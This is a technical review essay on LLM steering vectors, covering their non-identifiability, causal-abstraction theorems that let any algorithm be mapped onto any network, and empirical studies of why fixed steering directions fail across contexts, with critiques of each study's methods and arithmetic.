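Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's outputs do not determine which steering vector v someone added. A quantity is *identifiable* if no other value would produce the same observations. They ignore differences in length, since doubling v and halving its coefficient α leaves their product unchanged, and they assume the observer can read and edit activations at one layer.

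The proof is short. To first order, adding αv changes the output scores by αJv, where J is the Jacobian. Suppose that Ju = 0 for some non-zero vector u, so that a small step along u leaves every score unchanged. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u has the same first-order effect as v. So do v + 2u and v − 7u. The vectors that J sends to zero form its *null space*. If activations have n dimensions and J has rank r, the null space has n − r dimensions, and infinitely many vectors match v whenever r is less than n.

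Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then steer identically but differ as detectors. The activation (1, 0, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the first vector and −4 with the second. Successful steering therefore cannot support the detection claim.

The proof treats J as one matrix, although J(x) changes with the input x. For v and v + u to match on every prompt, u must lie in the null space of every J(x). Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this in an appendix and argue that the null spaces overlap because all prompts probe the same part of the output. Their diagram shows every prompt measuring only dimensions 1 to 139, but this is an illustration. They did not measure the overlap, and how much J changes between contexts is an empirical question.

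Even at a single prompt, the null space may contain only the zero vector. J has a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each activation dimension, so it has far more rows than columns and can have full column rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath answer that the *effective* rank is low, because many directions have less than 1 per cent of the effect of the strongest one. Adding a step along such a direction to a vector gives a nearly equivalent vector, but only if the step is short enough. At 1 per cent of the strongest effect, a step 100 times longer has the same effect as one along the strongest direction.

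The paper estimates the effective rank from a different matrix, the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. Ordinary text barely moves the activation along this matrix's low-variance directions, but a model might still react strongly to a push along one of them. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that nobody has shown that the two null spaces are the same.

The sample size also limits the estimate, because two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions. If each prompt contributes one activation, this method would classify at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as inert, however the model used them. The published inert fractions, 94 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen, are also miscalculated. Effective ranks of 57 out of 4,096 and 139 out of 2,048 would give 98.6 and 93.2 per cent. The published figures result only from dividing both ranks by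 1,000.

### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a vector v as the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then compared steering with v against steering with v + u on 100 new prompts, where u is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait.

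The measure of difference was Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. These values are close to the average difference of about 0.11 that chance alone would produce between two batches of 100 independent scores from the same distribution.

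Finding no difference between the effects of v and v + u is informative only if v itself changes the trait substantially. The paper states that the vectors reliably shift behaviour and plots trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but it gives no effect size for steered against unsteered text. It also doesn't state the length of v, which affects how much adding u changes the direction. If v has length 20, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than three degrees.

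An appendix accounts for length by making u as long as v. It measures how much the raw next-token scores change. This tests the proof directly, because a vector in the null space should not change them at all.

| Model and trait | Change from adding v | Further change from adding u |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
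| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |

Across the five traits, u moved the scores 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did in Qwen and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama, so a random vector of full length has a clear effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that adding u to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first change to the second ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. Most of this difference follows from geometry alone. The vectors v and v + u are one length of v apart, while v and a random vector are about √2 lengths apart, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If all directions had equal effects, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and the five Qwen ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios are lower because the replacement also removes v, which has a larger effect in Llama. For formality, Pythagoras'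 theorem gives a predicted change of √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4 from the replacement, and the measured change was 136.6.

The paper explains the trait results by comparing v to a steady wind and u to turbulence, meaning that u changes many scores but the changes do not add up to more or less formality. This may well be true, and it would mean that many vectors look alike when steering is judged by a trait score. But the trait scores come from experiments with a u of length 1, so the paper does not show that the trait persists when u has its full length.

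A second experiment compared vectors extracted as the difference of means with vectors extracted as the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's *d* between their effects was always below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite sentiment in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54 and a *d* of 0.19, as an example of nearly opposite vectors with equivalent effects.

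The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, though, so the same analysis could have returned the reversed vector, with a cosine of +0.54. To first order, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so if one version made the text more cheerful, the other would make it gloomier. When a vector with an arbitrary sign scores about the same as the difference of means, the simplest explanation is that neither changed sentiment much.

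Some other results fit equivalence poorly. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. In another test that also varied the topic and genre of the prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the ordinary prompts. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's *d* divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make *d* smaller for a given gap.

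The proof therefore holds wherever some direction has no effect on the model's output for any of the inputs in question, but these experiments do not show how common that is.

### What a generated vector can hide

Fixed vectors need a direction that the model ignores on every input. Generated vectors need much less, and the same algebra shows why.

Take inputs x₁ to x_N. Two fixed vectors v and v + u have the same first-order effects if

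J(x₁)u = 0, J(x₂)u = 0, …, J(x_N)u = 0

The same u has to satisfy every equation, so each new input can only reduce the choice. Now let an intervention function produce the vector g(x_i) for input x_i, and let a rival function produce g(x_i) + u_i. Their effects match if

J(x_i)u_i = 0 for each i separately

Each input has its own u_i, and the equations for different inputs do not constrain one another. A component of a fixed vector can go undetected only if it has no effect in any context, whereas for a generated vector it is enough that the component has no effect in the current context.

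For example, let the activation have three numbers and the output a single score, with a different Jacobian for each of two inputs.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Axes without effect | second and third | first and third |
| Output of function A, and its effect | (1, 5, 0), +1 | (0, 1, 0), +1 |
| Output of function B, and its effect | (1, −5, 0), +1 | (7, 1, 0), +1 |

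The third axis is the only direction in the null spaces of both Jacobians, so a fixed vector can hide a component from both outputs only along that axis. At the first input, (1, 5, 0) and (1, −5, 0) have the same effect, although their cosine is −0.92. If they were used as fixed vectors, one would raise the score by 5 at the second input and the other would lower it by 5. A function can produce either of them at the first input and a different vector at the second, so comparing outputs on these inputs cannot distinguish A from B. The fixed vector has one hidden dimension, and the function has four, two for each input. With N inputs and m ignored dimensions at each, a fixed vector has at most m hidden dimensions and an unrestricted function has Nm.

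Inspecting a steering vector can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the second axis stands for formality. The vector (1, 5, 0) has a cosine of 0.98 with that axis, so an engineer who compares generated vectors with known concept directions would call it a formality edit. But formality has no influence on the output at that input, and the whole effect comes from the small first component. Comparing J(x)g(x), the predicted change in the scores, avoids this mistake because J(x) maps the formality component to zero.

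Llama and Qwen rescale the final activation to a standard size just before computing the scores, so multiplying that activation by a positive number leaves the output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adding g(h) = h/2 to the activation h at that point therefore doesn't change the output, even though the added vector is large and differs between inputs. No nonzero fixed vector could do this for every input, because it would have to be parallel to every activation.

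Two things reduce the ambiguity elsewhere in the network. An edit at an earlier layer can leave the next token's scores unchanged and still affect later tokens, because the model attends to earlier positions as it generates text. A fully hidden edit must therefore leave the scores for later tokens unchanged too. A large edit can also move the activation to a point where the Jacobian is different, and the hidden part of the edit may then affect the output.

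The design of the function matters even more. CAST and DSAS only add multiples of one direction d. Wherever d has a first-order effect, different coefficients have different effects, so making the coefficient depend on the input adds no ambiguity there. L2S mixes at most 100 stored vectors, so any part of its steering vector that the Jacobian ignores must be a mixture of those vectors. If the Jacobian ignored 4,000 of 4,096 dimensions and the stored vectors spanned 100, it would still ignore at least 4 of those 100 at every input. L2S is also trained to reproduce measured differences between activations, which penalises any component absent from them, whereas training a generator only to produce the right text does not.

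### Searching a network for an algorithm

Output alone does not determine the edit, so a natural response is to look inside the network for the variable that the edit is supposed to change. Under the standard of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same consequences as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what this standard implies when any mapping between internal states and variables is allowed.

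One of the tasks is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm works out whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the right pair.

To test whether a network works this way, take a base input (a, a, b, c), where the left pair matches and the right does not, so the answer is "false". Take a source input (d, e, f, f), where the left pair does not match. Copying the stored left result from the source to the base leaves two pairs that do not match, and the algorithm now answers "true". The network should do the same when a researcher patches the corresponding part of its activation:

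h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

Here φ is the *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activation to new coordinates. The swap takes the coordinates for the left result from the source and the rest from the base, and φ⁻¹ converts the combined coordinates back to an activation. If φ is a rotation and the left result has a single coordinate, this is the patch along one direction described earlier.

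Researchers usually train φ so that the patched network gives the same answers as the algorithm, a method called *distributed alignment search*. They then report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If some φ gives perfect agreement, the algorithm is a *distributed abstraction* of the network. The abstraction is *input-restricted* if every swapped value comes from running a real input, as in the example.

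### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of every network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
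- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the design behind current language models, satisfy the second with probability 1 when their weights are random, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is very large, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

The proof builds a lookup table into the map φ. Different inputs give different activations, so each activation can serve as a label for its input, and φ can be arranged so that every coordinate carries the complete label. A swap then produces a combination that no ordinary input gives, such as the source's label in one coordinate and the base's label in the rest. This combination identifies both inputs, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. Because no ordinary input produces it, φ⁻¹ can send it to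 any activation. The proof chooses one from which the network gives that answer, so the map does the algorithm's computation and the network only reads out the result.

Training is not guaranteed to find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps and, for the hierarchical equality task, applied them to a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. Even when that network had random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 for guessing. In the trained network, linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network stores the result. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer and so did not show this difference.

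The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and their alignments reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy with random weights at every size. They also found alignments in fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so these results show that the problem also occurs in networks the proof doesn't cover.

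In another experiment, they trained small networks to use one of two algorithms for a logic task, then searched each network for both. When the network used the first algorithm, linear maps found it almost perfectly and scored only about 0.75 on the second. When it used the second, linear maps scored about 0.65 on the first. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly on both algorithms in both cases, so their scores did not show which algorithm the network used.

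Every kind of map stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples of it with over 99 per cent accuracy, but did not exceed 55 per cent on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but that map was apparently too complicated for the networks that Sutter and colleagues used as maps.

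### From interpreting a model to steering it

The theorem is about maps for interpreting a model. An alignment map has to be reversible, and it combines two runs. An intervention function takes one activation and adds a vector to it, so the theorem does not apply directly. The second and third assumptions are enough for a similar result, however. If different inputs give different activations, h identifies the input x. Choose any next token for each input, choose an activation a(x) from which the model produces that token, and set

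g(h) = a(x) − h

Then h + g(h) = a(x), and the model produces the chosen token. An unrestricted intervention function can therefore make a model follow any rule for choosing the next token, with the remaining layers serving as a decoder. If such a function produced correct refusals, this would show that g can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that the model represents harmfulness or that g uses the model's representation of it.

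A fixed vector cannot apply a rule to the input, because it adds the same few thousand numbers every time. In a gated method such as CAST or DSAS, the gate could classify inputs itself, but the edit still has to act along the fixed direction d. A function that also chooses the direction can do more of the computation that the model would otherwise do. The L2S network may have done this on the questions about objects in pictures.

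A flexible function can control a behaviour without having found the model's own mechanism, so the claim that it found the mechanism needs other evidence, such as causal tests that compare the edit with the model's own activations. The argument does not show that any particular trained function bypasses the model's mechanism, since real functions have limited size and training may favour using what the model already computes. It also gives no reason to doubt that learned interventions steer, which is enough for someone who only wants safer text, even if g itself computes the change in behaviour.

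### Which maps to allow

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and know of no principled way to choose which maps to allow.

One response is to vary the limit on the map's complexity and compare the results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map aligned almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and its alignment roughly followed the model's performance. The linear map therefore seems more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Its accuracy also sometimes exceeded the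 model's, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier and never settled it. Some checked how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported accuracy for probes of several levels of complexity. The second approach transfers easily to steering. An engineer can compare a fixed vector, a variable coefficient and progressively larger functions g, and see how much of the effect appears only when g is large enough to solve the task alone.

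Testing on unseen data is a stronger check for alignment maps. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test sentences differed but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. The non-linear map's earlier success on the randomly initialised model seems to have relied on memorising names.

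Testing on new inputs is less conclusive for intervention functions. Good results would rule out a lookup table, but they wouldn't show that the function uses the model's own computation, because a function that contains a competent classifier would also work on new inputs while bypassing that computation. Failure would count against either kind of function.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem with an older philosophical dispute. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the map is very strange, because the map specifies exactly how to control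 the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what happens on untried inputs. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares two judgements of sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map built from a list of past cases gives no such prediction. Restricting the maps is therefore justified when it picks out variables that the system would apply to new cases. Linear maps are a reasonable candidate because later layers can easily read linear information. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handled altered versions of a task, and they knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear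 representation. They still expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

Their account also explains why a perfect fit can be a bad sign. A state represents something only if it could also represent it wrongly. If a network sometimes treats two different faces as the same, we can count those cases as errors by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that matches it except in a few cases. A map flexible enough to match every output would build the errors into the algorithm, so nothing would count as a mistake. An intervention function that reproduces every desired output is suspect for a similar reason, because a model's own concept of honesty or harm probably has some mistakes in it.

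Linear maps are not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The paper's example is a model that uses grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are" and also has a neuron that records gender but affects nothing. With invented numbers, the first coordinate is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and the second is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". "The man next to the counter" then has the activation (−0.5, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (−0.5, 1).

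Patching from the second phrase into the first along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0.5, 0), and the model now writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Such features turned up in experiments with linear maps on pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

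## Measurements of whether a concept keeps one direction across contexts

If the steering vector changes with the input, we can no longer claim that one vector pushes towards the same concept in every context. How much is lost depends on whether that claim was ever true of fixed vectors.

Early evaluations mostly reported a vector's average effect, which can hide inputs on which it has the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Every question had two possible answers, and they recorded the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other. On the datasets that were hardest to steer, the effects often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, whereas noise around a small average effect would usually form a single cluster.

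Some of the reversals come from a bias toward particular answers. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that "A" and "B", and "Yes" and "No", were equally often the target answer. The vectors still worked better when the target was one particular letter or word, and the favoured one differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others. A vector that raised the score of "Yes", rather than promoting the concept it was named for, would produce this pattern. Its effect would be the same every time, but it would appear to work when "Yes" was the target and to reverse when "No" was.

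Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama's and Qwen's steerability across datasets. Vectors also kept working under moderate changes of context. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation between a dataset's steerability under the old and new prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people usually steer to get behaviour that the model does not already show.

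### Two explanations for a reversal

Suppose a vector promotes honesty in a chat and suppresses it in a news report. Under the *encoding explanation*, the model encodes honesty differently in the two texts, and later layers read it differently to match. Under the *response explanation*, the model encodes honesty the same way in both texts, but its later layers react differently to the same change.

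In either case, the later layers must react differently, because a fixed vector's first-order effect can vary only if the Jacobian J(h) does. The explanations differ in whether the encoding also changes. In this invented example, the activation has two numbers and the output is a single honesty score.

| | Encoding explanation | Response explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty adds, in the chat | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
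| Honesty adds, in the news report | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Jacobian in the chat | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Jacobian in the news report | (1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Effect of the chat's vector in the chat | +5 | +1 |
| Effect of the chat's vector in the news report | −3 | −1 |
| Effect of the news report's own vector there | +5 | −1 |

The effect of the chat's vector reverses in both columns, so steering with that vector alone cannot show whether the encoding has changed or only the response. The test in the last row can, because the news report's own vector works there if the encoding has changed and fails too if only the response has changed.

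Methods that compute a new vector for each prompt differ in which kind of variation they can correct for. L2S predicts how the desired behaviour changes a prompt's activations, so it can correct for variation in how the model encodes the concept, but not for variation in how the model responds. A method that follows the model's Jacobian could handle both, though its direction might have little to do with how the model encodes the concept.

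### What predicts whether a vector will work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations that steering would be unreliable. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 two-option datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the inputs, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

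Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets that scored higher on either of two measures. The first, *directional agreement*, is the cosine between the steering vector and each training example's difference vector, which is the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it. The second, *separability*, is how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

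In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun concludes that a straight direction is often too simple to approximate the behaviour. The correlation supports this version of the encoding explanation, but difference vectors can scatter for other reasons. The activations come from the answer token, and the target is "A" in half of the examples and "B" in the other half, so the letters add opposite components to the difference vectors. These components cancel in the average, but they lower directional agreement, most of all where the behaviour has only a weak effect on the activations. Badly written examples would lower it too. Separability may also be less dependable than it looked here, because Gao and colleagues cite later work in which it did not consistently track steering results.

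Different directions can also have similar effects. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines, since two vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine above 0.99 once each came from a few hundred examples. Low cosines are expected if the model largely ignores some components of a vector, as the null-space argument allows. Scattered difference vectors are therefore weak evidence that the concept has no common direction.

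### How much directions vary between questions

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated the effect of the question from the effect of the instruction in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 20 concepts, such as "humorous" or "maritime", they ran five pairs of opposed instructions on each of 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer.

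Robertson and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 and used an analysis of variance to find the sources of the differences among them. The question accounted for 42 per cent, the choice of instruction for 16 per cent, and the particular combination of the two for 42 per cent. They conclude that the concept's direction really does change with context, so no single vector can represent it.

The 42 per cent of the variance attributed to the question is probably too high. There was only one vector for each combination of question and instruction, so the remaining variance mixes real interaction with noise. With 100 questions and five instructions, the question would account for about 20 per cent of the variance even if the vectors were completely random. If all the remaining variance is noise, correcting for it lowers the question's share to a little over 30 per cent. The activations are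 also averages over the generated answers, which use different words for different questions, so some of the variation may come from the topic.

The 42 per cent share also doesn't show how much the vectors disagree overall. If the 500 vectors had an average cosine of 0.9, the total variance would be only about 0.1, and 42 per cent of that would hardly matter. A second measure, *granularity*, is more informative here. It is the average cosine between vectors from the same question divided by the average cosine over all pairs, computed from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The ratio exceeds 1 when the direction changes from one question to the next.

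Across the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity ranged from 0.73 to 1.30. In Gemma 3 27B it was below 1 for ten of the 20 concepts, meaning that vectors from the same question were no better aligned than vectors in general. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower steering scores (a correlation of −0.46) and take more trials to tune (0.44). The concepts that depended on context were fairly consistent between models. Humour and flattery depended on context in all three, while moralising did not.

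Robertson and colleagues nevertheless believe that a useful fixed vector often exists and that the difficulty is finding the right layer and coefficient. Limiting their search for both to the 15 layers where difference vectors agreed most reduced the number of trials by about 40 per cent. Although granularity was 1.11 for "graphical" (bringing up charts and diagrams whatever the topic), the best fixed vector in Gemma 3 27B scored 90.7 out of 100, compared with an average of 91.1 for instructions in the prompt.

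That score averages concept expression and coherence, so a fluent answer with no trace of the concept would get about 50. It is also a mean over 100 questions, the same ones used to choose the layer and coefficient. A high score shows that one vector can work well on average, but it may still have failed on some questions. The search raises the possibility that some earlier failures came from using one layer for every behaviour, as Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues did. However, Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly changed between datasets.

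### Three factors in a steering effect

All of these measurements concern how a concept changes the activations. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead measured how the later layers respond when the activations are pushed. They studied 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each model.

They represent a concept by a list of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. The concept's total probability is then r·p. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the scores by about s = J(h)v. The probability of token i changes by about

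p_i(s_i − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score change, weighted by the probabilities. A token gains only if its score rises more than average. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives a covariance between r and s, with each token weighted by its probability:

change in r·p ≈ Cov(r, s)

Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in r·p ≈ σ(s) × σ(r) × Corr(r, s)

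- *Capacity*, σ(s), is how strongly the output reacts to the vector at all.
- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), is how much room the concept's probability has to move. If that probability is P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.1 when P is 0.01.
- *Alignment*, Corr(r, s), is whether the reaction favours the concept's tokens over the others.

Suppose "cannot", "sure" and "maybe" have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and "cannot" is the only refusal token. If a vector changes their scores by 1, 1 and −1, capacity is 1, responsiveness is 0.43 and alignment is 0.58. Their product is 0.25, so adding a tenth of the vector raises the probability of "cannot" by about 0.025. In another text with the same probabilities, the same vector might change the scores by −1, −1 and 1. Capacity and responsiveness would stay the same, but alignment would be −0.58 and the vector would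 make refusal less likely.

Shafran and Geva added each concept's difference-of-means vector at one of the last eight positions in 16,000 passages of web text. They grouped the cases by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each high (top quarter) or low (bottom quarter). Compared with cases where all three were high, the effect was 84 per cent smaller when only capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, adding the vector suppressed its own concept.

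A low factor gives a small product almost as a matter of arithmetic. The experiment also shows that the first-order estimate remains a good guide to edits of a realistic size, and that the reversals found in multiple-choice tests occur in ordinary text with quite different concepts.

Even within a single text, the same vector can have very different effects at different positions. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added the vector for "green" at each position and estimated the effect on the last prediction. Alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the final position, and the estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at "green". They then used such estimates to select the best quarter of positions for steering. Applying the vector only there worked better than applying it at a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by an average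 of 44 per cent.

### Moving a direction to another text

If alignment varies because one fixed vector was badly estimated, a better vector might solve the problem. Shafran and Geva therefore computed the best direction for each text separately. This is the direction v* whose score changes correlate most closely with the concept's tokens:

v*(h) ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr

Here F converts score changes into probability changes, G = JᵀFJ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The calculation covered eight neutral texts per concept, at up to 16 positions in each.

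In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost perpendicular. In later layers they were more alike than directions for different concepts, but in most models their average cosine stayed below 0.2. Since cosines depend on the choice of coordinates and different directions can have the same effect, Shafran and Geva also took a direction from a donor text j and tried it in a recipient text i. They calculated

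Corr(r, J_i v*_j) / Corr(r, J_i v*_i)

which is the borrowed direction's alignment as a fraction of the alignment of the recipient's own best direction. A value of 1 would mean that the two are interchangeable. The average was below 0.1 in early layers and reached at most 0.4 in later ones.

This is the strongest direct evidence against the sameness claim, because it compares effects on the output and uses the best possible direction for each text. It is weaker evidence against fixed vectors, because the calculation favors directions that match the concept's tokens exactly, even if the output responds to them only weakly. A direction tuned so closely to one text may transfer badly even if a less exact one works in both. For example, suppose a concept's score rises fastest along (1, 3) in one text and along (1, −3) in another. Either direction lowers the score in the other text, but (1, 0)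 raises it in both, at about a third of the best rate.

The token lists may also exaggerate the differences. A concept's list contains every token that appeared in its positive training examples but never in the neutral ones. The list for expressions of trust might include "rely", "confidence" and the names of people trusted in those examples. The direction that most increases the list's total probability depends on which of its words fit the sentence, so that direction can change even if the model's internal concept of trust does not.

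Shafran and Geva measured the *effective dimension* of the sensitivity matrix G. This would be 25 if the output responded equally to 25 perpendicular directions and to no others. The median ranged from 23 to 47 across models, about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. Unlike Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate, this one depends on how the model's output responds.

Shafran and Geva conclude that only this small subspace affects the output, a stronger claim than their figures seem to support. Difference-of-means directions had 90 per cent more capacity than random ones, so a random direction still had about half as much. The model is much more sensitive to a few directions than to the rest, but the rest still affect the output.

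### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why the same steering vector works on one input and fails on another. Under their *cylindrical representation hypothesis*, every concept still has a fixed direction, but the directions overlap. For each text, they define an axis as the difference between the activation when an instruction asks for the concept and the activation without that instruction. A general steering vector never lies exactly along this axis. The part of the vector along the axis moves the text towards the concept, while the perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on which other concepts it contains.

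The hypothesis implies that we cannot tell from the axis alone which perpendicular pushes will help. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can give the same difference vector. In two dimensions, let "cat" be (1, 0), "happy" (0, 1) and "formal" (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could then come from adding "formal" or from adding both "cat" and "happy". The same vector may therefore affect two texts differently even if they have the same axis.

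Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat, with a further check in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Across pairs of texts with the same target concept, the similarity of the axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the coefficients at which the concept first appeared.

The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker. For each text, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors at 20 different lengths. Three perpendicular directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among these vectors, and the first alone captured 79 per cent. But every optimisation started from the same difference vector, scaled to a different length, so the starting vectors all lay on one line and a dominant axis was almost guaranteed.

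Their random control has a similar limit. Rotating the push around the axis changed the average loss by 0.51 with the optimised directions and by 0.07 with random ones. This shows that optimised directions matter more than random ones, which would be true under almost any hypothesis. The 0.51 change is also small compared with the average loss of about 39. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that cannot be verified directly.

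### Which studies can separate the explanations

To choose between the encoding and response explanations, one needs both measurements for the same inputs.

| Study | Measures the encoding in each context? | Measures the response in each context? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | No | Yes, as the change in answer scores |
| Braun and colleagues | Yes, as difference vectors | Yes, but compares the two by dataset |
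| Robertson and colleagues | Yes, as difference vectors | Only averaged over questions |
| Shafran and Geva | No, one vector per concept | Yes, through the Jacobian |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, as each text's axis | Yes, as the coefficient at which the concept appears |

Across datasets, concepts with more scattered difference vectors are harder to steer, which supports the encoding explanation. The correlation of −0.034 between individual texts supports the response explanation instead, because texts with similar encodings did not respond similarly. Both results could hold if scatter determines how hard a concept is to steer overall and other features of a text determine whether steering fails on it. The second result also depends on a coarse measurement, the first coefficient at which a language model judged the concept to be present in 32 tokens of output. Noise in that measurement would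 push the correlation towards zero.

The decisive test gives each text its own difference vector, as in the last row of the earlier table. Gao and colleagues came close in another experiment that gradually removed the part of a shared vector perpendicular to each text's axis. When all of it was gone, leaving only a push along the text's own difference vector, the concept needed a larger coefficient to appear and the text stayed coherent for longer. If varying encodings were the whole problem, removing the mismatched part should have helped the concept appear, but it also shortened the vector, which would delay the concept and preserve coherence under either explanation. Rescaling the remaining push to the original length would have settled which explanation was right.

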